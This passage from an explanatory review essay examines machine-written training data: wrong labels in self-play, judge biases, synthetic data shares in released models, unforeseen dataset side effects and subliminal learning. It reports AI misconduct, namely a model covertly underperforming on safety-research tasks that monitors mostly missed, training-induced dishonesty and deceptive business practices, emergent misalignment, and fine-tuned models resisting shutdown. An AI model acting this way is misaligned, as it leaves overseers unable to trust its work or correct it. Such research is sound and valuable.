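Without a rubric, the judges did no better than chance overall. GPT-4o-Mini picked the better response in only 24% of the length examples, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 28% of the formatting examples. Rubrics helped every model on every bias. With rubrics, GPT-OSS-120B had the highest average, 84%, while two models built specifically for judging reached only 65%. With 50 examples per bias, gaps of a few points between models mean very little.

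The examples were meant to expose these weaknesses, so the same judges would presumably do better on ordinary responses. But as training pushes the solver towards longer answers, or whatever else scores well, the hard cases become common, and the developers would see the average reward go up.

Yu, Mou and colleagues don't say who wrote the rubrics, which matters because developers know part of what the training rewards when a person writes the rubric. If the model being trained writes its own, the rubric and the responses can have the same blind spots.

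### What a benchmark score misses and a hand check finds

In R-Zero, maths scores improved steadily over three rounds while the share of wrong training labels rose from 29.0% to 51.2%, according to Gemini's marking. A developer who watched only the scores would have missed the rise in wrong labels, because benchmarks test the solver on separate questions with known answers and don't check the training labels.

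Developers can't infer the error rate from a drop in scores either. R-Zero's 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until the third round, when 48.8% were right. Huang, Yu and colleagues conclude that wrong labels are not the main cause of the decline, and suggest that a loss of diversity may matter more. For open-ended writing, scores are even weaker evidence because the usual benchmarks also rely on model judges, which may share the training judge's preferences.

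Checking some labels by hand is a more direct test, and it needn't be a large job. Suppose people check n labels chosen at random and find that a share p are wrong. The true error rate will usually be within about

2√(p(1 − p)/n)

of p. If 37 of 100 labels are wrong, the true rate is probably between 27% and 47%. That is imprecise, but it is more than enough to show that the labels are in poor shape. The size of the full dataset hardly matters. At ten minutes a question, the work would take one person about two days.

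Each round needs a new sample because the error rate changes. If the true rate rose from 21% to 37%, as GPT-4o's marking of R-Zero suggests, two samples of 100 would probably show the change. Smaller changes need more labels. Even with the 200 questions per round that Huang, Yu and colleagues used, the fall in accuracy from 69% to 63% could, on its own, be chance.

Reading the labels also shows what kind of errors they contain. Some questions will have no single answer, and some labels will repeat the same mistake, like the missing 5s in the 100! problem. But the checkers must be able to solve the problems themselves. Even Cobbe and colleagues' contractors sometimes disagreed about school arithmetic, and people will disagree more about competition maths or which of two essays is better.

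A small sample will probably miss rare errors. If one label in 1,000 has a particular fault, a check of 100 labels has about a 10% chance of including at least one example. To have a 95% chance, people would need to check about 3,000.

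## How does machine-written data compare with the human-written data it replaces?

R-Zero, J-Zero and the other self-play systems are research projects, and most of their models have 14 billion parameters or fewer. Whether the models people use have the same problems depends on how much of their training data is machine-written. It also depends on how well developers knew the human-written data it replaced, and they may not have known it very well.

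### How much of the data models write

The largest reported amounts of machine-written data are for pretraining. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining, and four of the models were trained on the same corpus of 22 trillion tokens. If that corpus includes all the synthetic text exactly once, about 45% of the corpus is synthetic.

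The proportions are similar for Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from the company Arcee AI. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), another company, DatologyAI, generated over 8 trillion tokens: about 6.5 trillion of web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 0.8 trillion of code. Most of this is based on human writing. DatologyAI chose good web pages and had models rewrite them, for instance by turning an article into questions and answers or making it read more like a lesson, so the wording comes from a model but the facts come mainly from a person.

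Developers may generate far more data than they use. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the chip company NVIDIA translated English documents into 22 Indian languages, producing 2.83 trillion tokens. The training stage that drew on them was 100 billion tokens long, and 10 billion of those were Indian-language text, some of it written by people. So that stage used less than 0.4% of what NVIDIA had generated.

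For an earlier and larger NVIDIA model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) combines filtered web pages and synthetic web text in one figure, about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. The model card that NVIDIA (2026) published is more detailed. It lists 51 synthetic datasets for pretraining, usually with the generator and the seed data. Thirty of them have a stated size, and these add up to about 1.6 trillion tokens. For the other 21, the size is "Undisclosed". (Over a quarter of the 1.6 trillion is code that a model extracted from web pages, which some developers wouldn't call synthetic at all.)

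| Model | Tokens used in training | Machine-written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, four of the six models | 22 trillion | about 10 trillion generated |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion, from a mix of 20 trillion | over 8 trillion generated |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 trillion | about 1.6 trillion in the datasets with stated sizes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, Indian-language stage | 100 billion | 2.83 trillion generated, under 10 billion used |

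*It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained only on synthetic data, the main one with about 600 million parameters. They matched some models trained on 80 to 700 times as many tokens and did worse than others.

Most of the fine-tuning data that open developers describe is machine-written. Other models generated Olmo 3's reasoning examples and much of Nemotron 3 Ultra's fine-tuning data, including about 370,000 conversations in which a DeepSeek model uses a computer's command line. In its model card, NVIDIA lists 8.6 million English samples for post-training and 138,000 in each of nine other languages, but doesn't report what share of the total a model wrote. Sometimes the generator belongs to the same family as the model being trained. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team had an earlier, larger Qwen model write questions and answers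 about web pages, as well as whole coding sessions.

There are fewer figures for reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports more than 1,800 task environments and 85,000 prompts, some of which DeepSeek built from real software issues. A sample of 50 synthetic tasks proved hard even for the model that had written them. Training on synthetic tasks alone improved the model's scores on other agent benchmarks, while training only on code and search tasks did not. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also describes reinforcement learning in a mix of real and synthetic environments. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reviews the reports for these two models and three other Chinese ones, and concludes that synthetic data is central to how they learn to act as agents. None of the five developers released that data or explained in detail how they made it. NVIDIA's card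 gives no size for most of the synthetic datasets it labels as reinforcement-learning data.

Closed labs disclose less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms the use of synthetic data but gives no amount. Nobody can say exactly how much unlabelled machine-written text enters a corpus, because people now publish a great deal of it on the web and crawlers collect it along with everything else.

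No leading lab appears to have said that it trains its released models with a closed self-play curriculum. DeepSeek's synthetic tasks come close, but the team generated them before training on them and did not reward a proposer. A lab could be using self-play without saying so, but the public evidence suggests that released models have the problems that come with machine-written examples and answers, while the loss of purpose in a self-play curriculum still mostly affects research systems.

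### Did developers know the older data?

One objection is that developers never knew what was in their human-written training data either, because there was too much to read. At three quarters of a word per token, 10 trillion tokens of English is about 7.5 trillion words. One person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 57,000 years to read them. A thousand people reading full time for a year would get through roughly 0.4%. These figures are the same whether people or models wrote the text.

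Researchers who examined human-written corpora after their release kept finding things the developers had not documented. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a cleaned-up web crawl used to train many language models. They found a surprising amount of text from patents and US military websites, some machine-translated text, and questions from benchmarks used to test models. They also found that a filter that dropped pages containing words on a blocklist had disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups.

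The situation was worse for less common languages. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022) had people check samples from 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. At least 15 of the collections had no usable text.

Smaller, more carefully assembled datasets were often poorly documented. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced the sources and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for over 70% of them, and had licence error rates above 50%. A licence is among the easiest things to record about a dataset, so developers who relied on these sites probably knew little about the rest of a dataset's origin.

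Developers also rely on sampling to learn what human-written data contains. For its model card, NVIDIA checked 3,000 samples from each of several datasets for mentions of demographic groups. Most samples contained no explicit mention of age, gender or ethnicity. In two collections of web pages and PDFs, "male" appeared more often than "female", and "White" made up 43% to 44% of mentions of ethnicity. These averages are useful, but they don't show what any particular document contains.

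So the objection is largely right for pretraining, but much weaker for the smaller datasets of post-training. At about 100 words for each problem and its solution, one person could read all 8,500 problems in GSM8K in 57 hours. At one minute per sample, which is far too little for a long coding session, NVIDIA's 9.8 million post-training samples would take one full-time reader about 82 years. Human authors were expensive enough to keep most post-training datasets fairly small. Generators removed that limit, so developers can no longer read everything.

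### The case that machine-written data is easier to know

A developer who keeps good records can know some things about machine-written data that nobody knows about a web page. One is why the data was written, since somebody had to ask for it. In *Autodata* (2026), a model reads computer science papers and writes exam questions about them. Its prompt shows what the questions are for and why one obvious kind is missing. It specifies a single question that requires reasoning rather than recall, and a marking scheme with 10 to 15 weighted criteria, some of which catch specific mistakes. It also rules out questions of the form "explain why X works", because weak models already score about 74% on them.

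Developers can also rerun a generator. The K2-Horizon team released the software pipelines for its later training stages so that other people can regenerate the data. The new text won't match the old word for word, because models generate text partly at random, and the method fails if the original generator is no longer available. But a developer can change one line of the prompt, generate another thousand examples and see what difference it made, which isn't possible with text that people wrote for the web.

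The developer can fix the topics beforehand, too. Part of Nemotron 3 Ultra's legal data concerns diversity jurisdiction, the rule that lets US federal courts hear certain disputes between citizens of different states. NVIDIA's software filled in templates with random names, along with states and legal claims from two fixed lists, and a model then reworded some of the questions. The team could have described the whole range of cases before generating any of them. (This is a friendly example, since a template leaves the model little room to do anything else.)

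When a model generates data from an existing document, the developer can check the output against the original, which isn't possible for an ordinary web page because it has no original. NVIDIA kept the English source with each of its Indian-language translations. For safety examples in six other languages, the team translated the examples back into English, measured how close they were in meaning to the originals, and discarded the 10% to 15% whose meaning had changed too much.

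These advantages depend on having the records. A developer who buys data may never see the prompts. For several datasets from outside suppliers, NVIDIA's card lists the generator as undisclosed or unknown. Trinity Large's developers got all their pretraining data through DatologyAI, so DatologyAI may hold much of the detailed knowledge about it.

### What the prompt leaves out

A prompt shows what someone asked for, but the model may write something else. When a member of the Self-Instruct team read 200 of GPT-3's examples, only 54% were sound in every part, a figure no one could have got from the prompts. Generators have improved greatly since 2022, but they still don't always write what was asked for.

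In a recent example, NVIDIA gave models real software issues to fix and recorded everything they did. Many recordings ended with a finished task but included behaviour that the team didn't want another model to copy. Some models edited and tested repeatedly without making progress, and others mostly read files and changed very little. The team excluded these recordings, as well as those with certain operations in Git, the program that tracks changes to code. The recordings contained the required fixes, so a developer comparing them with the prompts would have thought the data was fine.

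In internal audits, NVIDIA also found that some generators occasionally wrote reasoning and answers that favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. The Olmo 3 team had to remove similar material. NVIDIA removed every example that matched certain keywords and patterns. But it describes some of the slant as implicit, and a keyword search is poor at finding slant that doesn't use the expected words.

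A model may even do worse work on purpose, or nearly so. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% in matched tasks presented as capabilities work. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, although OpenAI did not find the exact cause. These tasks did not involve writing training data, but if a generator behaved the same way, its prompts would look normal and the data would be worse than the developer thought.

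A different problem is that one author's habits recur throughout the data. Suppose each example misses what the developer intended by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and that the misses of any two examples have correlation ρ. The average miss over n examples then has a standard deviation of

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With a million independent authors, ρ is 0 and the result is 0.001σ, so individual quirks almost cancel out. With a single generator and a correlation of 0.01, the result is about 0.1σ, a hundred times as large, and generating more examples hardly reduces it. People on the web aren't fully independent, since they copy each other and follow fashions, but no one person writes 400 billion tokens of a corpus, as two models did for one of the datasets on NVIDIA's card.

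*It's All Training* offers tentative evidence that machine-written text is more uniform than human-written text. Its fitted curves suggest that a model's error in predicting the next token would level off at a lower value on the synthetic corpus than on collections of Wikipedia pages and educational PDFs. The result is preliminary, and prediction errors on different corpora aren't directly comparable, but one would expect text to be easier to predict when its author favors certain patterns.

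Repetition makes a model's habit easier to find in a sample, and the developer may be able to remove every case with one filter, but someone still has to recognise the habit as a fault. A model that checks the data may not, especially if it shares the habit. For the twelve main Indian languages, NVIDIA used Google's Gemma 4 to write each translation, score it out of 100 and rewrite it if it scored below 75. People reviewed only a sample, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* acknowledges that the model may favour its own work.

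### Origin, content, purpose and effect

Developers know more about a well-documented synthetic dataset than about a web crawl, but less than they know about a human-written dataset like GSM8K.

| | Web text | Data that developers commission from people | Machine-written data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A web address and perhaps a date; the author is often unknown | A contractor whom the developer can ask | A generator, a prompt and perhaps a source document, if someone kept them |
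| Content | Samples only; errors from many authors | Small datasets can be read in full | Samples only; the same errors can recur throughout |
| Purpose | It passed a filter | The instructions to the contractors | The prompt; in a self-play curriculum, only a general rule for rewarding tasks |
| Effect | Experiments on whole datasets | Experiments on whole datasets | Experiments on whole datasets, with results that can depend on which model wrote the data |

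The usual way to measure a dataset's effect, which is to train with and without it and compare the results, works for all three kinds. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports, for instance, that adding the legal datasets to a smaller Nemotron model raised its average score on a set of legal tests from 64.6 to 74.7. But those datasets include actual regulations and court opinions as well as machine-written questions, so the result doesn't show how much the questions contributed. In the Indian-language stage, scores rose by 5 to 10 points on all five benchmarks, but NVIDIA did not separate the effect of the translations from that of the natural text.

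Machine-written data that helps one model may not help another. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, tested this with text that several models generated without a prompt. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on about 5 million tokens from each. The model gained most from its own text. Text from a larger Qwen2.5 model came second, ahead of text from Qwen3-8B, which is more capable but was trained differently. Text from a small Llama model helped least and often did harm. A Llama model trained on the Qwen text did no better than one trained on its own text, which suggests that the Qwen text was not simply better.

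Alemohammad and colleagues then tried to predict these effects from the text. Similarity to the test questions didn't predict them, since samples unlike anything in GSM8K raised the GSM8K score about as much as samples closer to it. The average probability that the small Qwen model assigned to each token didn't predict them either. Its own text and the Llama text scored nearly the same on that measure, averaging 9.10 and 9.01 (lower means more predictable), but only its own text improved the model's reasoning. The models in this experiment were small and some of the gains faded with further training, so the same ranking may not hold for a model like Trinity Large.

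If this does hold more widely, a developer needs to know where machine-written data came from, partly to predict its effect. Two generators given the same job will write different examples, and a reader may not notice the differences that affect the model being trained. In subliminal learning, for example, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text has no visible connection to that trait.

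## Can a reader tell what a dataset will teach a model?

A developer can read every line of a dataset and still be wrong about what a model will learn from it. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7, a released model, in business skills and in holding its own against hostile AI agents, and later found that this training had contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic left that training out of the next model, Claude Opus 4.8.

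### The training that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's account is a few sentences in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the testing report published with the model. Anthropic writes that it monitors how different training environments affect a model's behaviour, and that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It doesn't say how or when it discovered the problem, or how much of the dishonesty came from this training.

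There were probably other causes. Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run simulated businesses, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, also used deceptive business practices. Anthropic doesn't say whether those two models had the same training.

The removal hurt performance on Vending-Bench 2, one of Andon Labs' tests. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, haggling with suppliers by email. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. Anthropic says this is because Opus 4.8 fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

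Some of that drop may have nothing to do with the missing training. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 at the highest setting. It therefore had to condense its notes more than twice as often to make room, and Andon Labs suspects that it lost information as a result. At a lower setting, the balances were $7,971 for Opus 4.7 and $5,787 for Opus 4.8, a fall of 27% instead of 73%. The smaller fall is probably the better guide to the effect of the missing training, though the two models differ in other ways too. Opus 4.8 was also somewhat easier to hijack with hidden instructions, which could be another effect of dropping practice against hostile agents, but Anthropic doesn't make that connection.

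Anthropic doesn't say who or what wrote the business training. It lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the sources for Opus 4.8 as a whole, but that doesn't show whether other models wrote this one component of Opus 4.7's training. The word "environments" suggests reinforcement learning, in which case people or models supplied the situations and the scoring, and Opus 4.7 wrote the attempts itself. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) calls the material a dataset and says the discovery came after the model's release, but the system card supports neither detail.

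The link is easy to see in hindsight, since bluffing often gets a negotiator a better price. But a reviewer who read the same exercises beforehand could just as easily have predicted that the model would get better at spotting other people's lies.

### Insecure code and old bird names

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole the answer didn't mention. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should rule over humans. Researchers now call this spread from narrow training to broad bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

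In one comparison, the team kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure examples for a security class. Training on this version did not produce the broad misalignment. A reviewer who checked only the code would have found the same faults in both datasets.

A security expert would have flagged the code, but the second well-known case gives a reader less to object to. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to name bird species using obsolete names from the time of the naturalist John James Audubon. GPT-4.1 then behaved more generally as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by citing the telegraph as a major recent invention. Nothing in the training data mentioned telegraphs or the date.

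The effect depends on the model as well as the data. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the nineteenth-century persona was broad in GPT-4.1, much weaker in an open model, and not statistically significant in Qwen3-8B. Someone who read only the list of birds could not have predicted which result each model would show.

Researchers disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects. One popular explanation is that the model infers what kind of character would write the answers and adopts that character's other traits. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes this. It argues that the spread is ordinary generalisation, which weakens as questions get further from the training data. It also argues that researchers can predict the spread from how the original model represents the questions and the training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What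 Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would appear.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open because supporters of each explanation have tested it on different models and data. Measured rates of misalignment also vary considerably with the judge and threshold. But if the second explanation is right, predicting an effect requires access to the model, and reading the text more carefully will be of limited help.

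### Side effects from correct examples

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced unwanted behaviour to data that, unlike insecure code, had nothing wrong with it. The paper studied Tülu 3, an earlier Allen Institute model whose developers released all of its roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples.

About 250 of those examples teach the model to correct a false assumption. Asked when James Watt invented the airplane, the model should answer that he didn't. Each example is accurate and useful, but Tülu 3 also learned to reject true claims worded the same way, and would deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. To check the cause, Murray and colleagues trained more models with different numbers of these examples. The models rejected fewer true claims when the researchers removed examples or added correctly answered questions about real inventions. They still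 rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

The flaw was therefore that the data had too few questions of the form "When did X invent Y?" where the answer was a date, and a reader could not have seen that from any single example. A reader would also be unlikely to see any of the 250 examples, because a random sample of 200 from the whole set has about a 5% chance of including at least one.

Other habits came from accidents of wording:

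- Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with computer code. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset, codealpaca. (OpenAI models wrote the datasets that go by that name, so "elucidate" may well be a generator's habit.)
- The model sometimes said that the Allen Institute had made other companies' models. Only 220 training prompts covered its own identity.
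- One mathematics dataset used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, in 23% of its questions, against 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. About 65% of its answers used a Python algebra package, which Tülu 3 had no way to run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary maths questions, the model used the package 50% more often, invented its output, and got more answers wrong.

The LaTeX habit survived reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a program checked the final answers. This kind of check penalises a habit only when it leads to a wrong answer, and the LaTeX habit evidently didn't cause enough wrong answers during training to be removed.

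Similar behaviour appears in commercial models. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Murray and colleagues couldn't find the cause because Anthropic doesn't release its training data. The Tülu 3 results cover only fine-tuning data and single replies, so they don't show how many of a model's oddities begin this way.

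### What 21 researchers could predict

We already know what the datasets in these cases taught the models, which makes the signs look more obvious than they were. Ye and colleagues, from the research lab Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether experts could predict side effects without being told what they were. They used 64 small datasets with known side effects, each containing around 150 questions and answers.

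In one dataset from the same collection, people ask for everyday help, such as how to get two dinners out of a rotisserie chicken, what to use instead of cumin in taco meat, or how to explain to a child why you carry the one. After training on it, a small Qwen model planned a Saturday night for a user who was driving friends around, and suggested setting up a bar in the back seat with a cooler of beer. The model's average score for treating drinking and driving as normal rose from 0.10 before training to 0.22 after, on a scale from 0 to 1.

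Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning researchers, most of them doctoral students or more senior. Each participant read nine datasets and chose from eight behaviours, such as threatening the user, resisting shutdown or acting like someone from the nineteenth century. They saw ten examples at first and could open the rest, which they did about a third of the time. One of the nine datasets was an attention check whose examples openly showed the behaviour, and Ye and colleagues excluded the four people who got it wrong. That is reasonable in a study of skill, but a company's reviewers will also be inattentive at times.

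The remaining 21 made 168 predictions and got 63% right, while a random guess would have been right about half the time. Each prediction was a choice among eight behaviours. When Ye and colleagues retrained models on the datasets, a typical dataset caused about four of the eight, including some that nobody had been looking for, and they accepted any of these as correct. Under the stricter method, only the behaviour for which the dataset was chosen counts as correct, so a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time.

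| | Any behaviour the dataset caused | Only the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| 21 researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model | 86% | 57% |
| Answering "resists shutdown" every time | 67% | 12.5% |

The researchers beat chance under both methods, but not by much. They gave 105 right answers where guessing would have produced about 83.

The last row of the table follows from another of Ye and colleagues' findings, that 43 of the 64 datasets made the model more likely to resist being shut down. A participant who ignored the data and predicted more resistance every time would have done slightly better than the experts did by reading it. Ye and colleagues think that fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had often answered with a stock disclaimer before.

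GPT-5.6 Sol benefited from the same quirk. In the 82 trials where it missed the intended behaviour, it answered "resists shutdown" 64 times, and 44 of those answers counted as correct. Only 12 of its other misses earned credit. Under the stricter scoring, this answer gives no overall advantage and the model still leads by 57% to 21%, so it detected something that the researchers missed. However, larger models were not consistently better at the task.

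In some ways the test was easier than a developer's job. The participants knew that every dataset had a side effect, worked from a list of candidates, and could read the whole dataset in one sitting. Without a list, the task is harder even for a strong model. When Claude Opus 4.8 suggested four possible side effects for each dataset in the full collection, its best suggestion fully matched the intended behaviour for 19% of the datasets, and none of the four matched even partly for another 19%.

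In another way the test was harder than normal work, because Ye and colleagues were collecting datasets whose effects are hard to foresee, and most training data presumably has fewer surprises. A developer therefore can't use the 63% to estimate how often a review of ordinary data will go wrong. Participants also did worse when a dataset looked more like ordinary training data. They were 22 points above chance on the third that looked least natural, but only 7 points above chance on the third that looked most natural. Their accuracy rose with their stated confidence, so they had some sense of their own limits, but they described most of their answers as educated guesses.

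### How general are these effects?

Ye and colleagues first measured each effect on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. They then trained five other models from the Qwen and Llama families on each of the 6,575 datasets in the collection. The effect appeared in all five models for 72% of the datasets, and in the largest, which has 14 billion parameters, for 82%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the side effects are largely properties of the data. If so, it would be reasonable to try to predict them from the data alone.

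That is hard to reconcile with Alemohammad and colleagues' finding that text from one generator helps some models and harms others. The difference may be due to what each team measured. Alemohammad and colleagues looked at reasoning scores, while the other team looked at whether an unwanted behaviour became more common at all. Any increase counted, and Ye and colleagues later found that random samples of ordinary post-training data were enough to produce one for some behaviours, so part of the 72% may reflect what almost any fine-tuning does to a small model. The rate was also lower for the datasets that matter most, those whose effect is hard to predict. When model reviewers had all failed to identify the intended behaviour, only 53% of the datasets affected all five models, compared with 84% of those whose effect the reviewers predicted.

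Another reason for caution is that the datasets are tiny by commercial standards. A side effect that appears after training on 150 examples might vanish among a million others, though the 220 identity prompts in Tülu 3 show that this doesn't always happen. Many of the effects are also modest. For example, the self-harm and threat datasets that Ye and colleagues print changed only a handful of test answers. Some effects don't reappear when the training is repeated. When the team retrained on 540 datasets from an updated version of the collection, only 66% met the updated standard again for their intended behaviour.

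The study shows that trained people, given time to read and a short list of possible answers, could not reliably match ordinary-looking text to its effect on a model. It is weaker evidence about how large the danger is.

### When nobody reads the data

A reader can estimate how many of R-Zero's labels are wrong by checking a random sample, because each label is right or wrong on its own. But a reader could find every answer correct in a sample of Tülu 3's invention questions and still miss the side effect of training on them. To predict that effect, the reader would have to notice how the examples were distributed and what was missing, and then guess what a model would learn from this.

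Self-generated data makes it harder to tell what a model will learn. Tülu 3's developers assembled their data from named datasets with known aims, so Murray and colleagues could connect the model's habit of contradicting people to a set of examples that taught it to push back. A self-play curriculum is a single stream of tasks, which aren't grouped by aim unless someone labels them. The tasks are also likely to be lopsided, because the proposer drifts towards whatever earns reward. Developers may not test widely enough to notice how this affects the model. Zhao and colleagues tested the Absolute Zero Reasoner in detail only on coding and mathematics, so they could have missed side effects on other subjects.

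Reading a dataset is still useful for finding wrong answers, political slant and copied text. But developers can't rely on it to predict how a model will behave, and in self-play people may not read the data at all. Software can screen the data for likely effects, though a generator can also pass on traits through text that shows a reader no sign of them. Otherwise, developers have to test the trained model widely, including on subjects unrelated to the data.

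Even then, finding a side effect is only useful if developers can act on it. Anthropic could drop the business training because it was a separate component. If the unwanted lesson comes from a curriculum that the model wrote as it learned, there may be no separate component to drop. Each task depended on the model that earlier tasks had produced, so removing some tasks means running the rest of the curriculum again, and the model will write different tasks the second time.

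## Can machine-written data pass on traits that no reader can see?

Tülu 3 tended to answer formal questions with code, partly because of the word "elucidate" in its training data, which a reader who knew what to look for could have found. In subliminal learning, a model with some trait writes data that has no visible connection to the trait, and a second model acquires the trait by training on that data, so there may be nothing for a reader to find.

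Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published a paper on it, *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data*, in *Nature* in April 2026.

### Owls from numbers

In the best-known experiment by Cloud and colleagues, one copy of a model (the "teacher") writes data that another copy (the "student") learns from. The researchers give the teacher a standing instruction to love owls and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that isn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tune the student on the rest, without the owl instruction. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, it answers "owl" much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

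Hadley and Gultepe (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* and printed some of the data. A small Gemma model with the owl instruction continued the list 817, 53, 29, 751, 372 with 43, 19, 582, 291, 857. They trained each student on 30,000 such lists from its own base model. Students based on Llama 3.1 8B then named the teacher's animal almost every time.

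The usual control is another student, trained on numbers that the same model wrote without the instruction to prefer owls. This control shows that number lists alone don't create a preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues also had other models inspect the lists, and put hundreds or thousands of examples into a student's prompt without changing its weights. Neither test revealed the animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in computer code and worked reasoning as well as in numbers. Misaligned behaviour was also passed on, not only animal preferences. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, tested lists of first names, colours and minerals, and summaries of news stories. With first names, preferences for all nine animals they tried transferred strongly. With news summaries, a preference for whales reached nearly 100%, but a preference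 for giraffes didn't transfer at all.

When the animal was a lion, some of the teacher's lists of names contained visible hints, such as Lionel, Leo and Leon. A GPT-4.1 judge removed these, along with Alison and Lyle, and rejected more than three quarters of the lists that had passed the first filter, but the students still learned to prefer lions.

### Why imitation can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen. The argument is short if the student imitates the teacher's outputs under a squared loss:

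1. The teacher and the student start with the same parameters, θ. The teacher's then change to θ + d, where d is small. For example, d might come from a little training that favours owls.
2. Let J be the matrix of derivatives, which gives the change in each output for a small change in each parameter. To first order, the teacher's outputs on the training questions differ from the student's by Jd.
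3. The student's loss is half the squared difference between the two sets of outputs. Gradient descent on this loss moves the student's parameters along JᵀJd.
4. The inner product of that movement with d is dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖². This is a squared length, so it can't be negative.

A small enough step therefore never moves the student further from the teacher, whatever the questions are about. If d came from a small gradient descent step on some objective, then to first order the student's step also improves the student's performance on that objective or leaves it unchanged.

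Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, both starting at 0. Its liking for owls is b, and the number it writes is a + 0.5b. The teacher has a = 0 and b = 0.1, so it writes 0.05. The student starts at 0 and trains only to write the same number. Here J = (1, 0.5), Jd = 0.05 and JᵀJd = (0.05, 0.025), so both parameters rise. With small steps, training ends at a = 0.04 and b = 0.02, where the student also writes 0.05. It now has a fifth of the teacher's liking for owls, although no example mentioned owls.

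A student from a different base model, in which the number is a − 0.5b, also starts by writing 0. It reaches 0.05 with a = 0.04 and b = −0.02, so it learns the same number but its preference for owls falls.

The theorem guarantees the direction of the effect but not its size. If the number didn't depend on b, Jd would be zero and nothing would transfer. The argument also assumes a shared starting point, small changes, and a student that sees the teacher's full outputs, but real students usually see only a filtered sample of text. Most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, so they don't move exactly along JᵀJd. In many of the experiments, the teacher is given an instruction and its weights are unchanged, so strictly speaking there is no d. The theorem therefore only partly explains the owl result.

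### When the base models differ

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models, as the theorem suggests. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this more closely. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models, because some versions differ only in their initial random weights or in the order of their pretraining data. They trained thousands of students on number lists and counted those that ended up with a stronger preference than every control student.

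| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance would rarely put more than about 5% of students above every control, so some transfer occurred in every row. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but the effect is far larger with one. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models tended to follow very long training, which made the students somewhat worse at ordinary text.

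### What carries the trait?

Researchers proposed several explanations in 2026. They disagree mainly about whether the signal consists of associations that many models share or of quirks in one model's weights.

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, by Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues, explains the effect through an approximate regularity in language models called log-linearity. Syla and Li (2026) set out the argument in notes from a lecture by Abhishek Shetty, one of the paper's authors. For an instruction s, a question p and a response r, the log-probability of the response is roughly an inner product:

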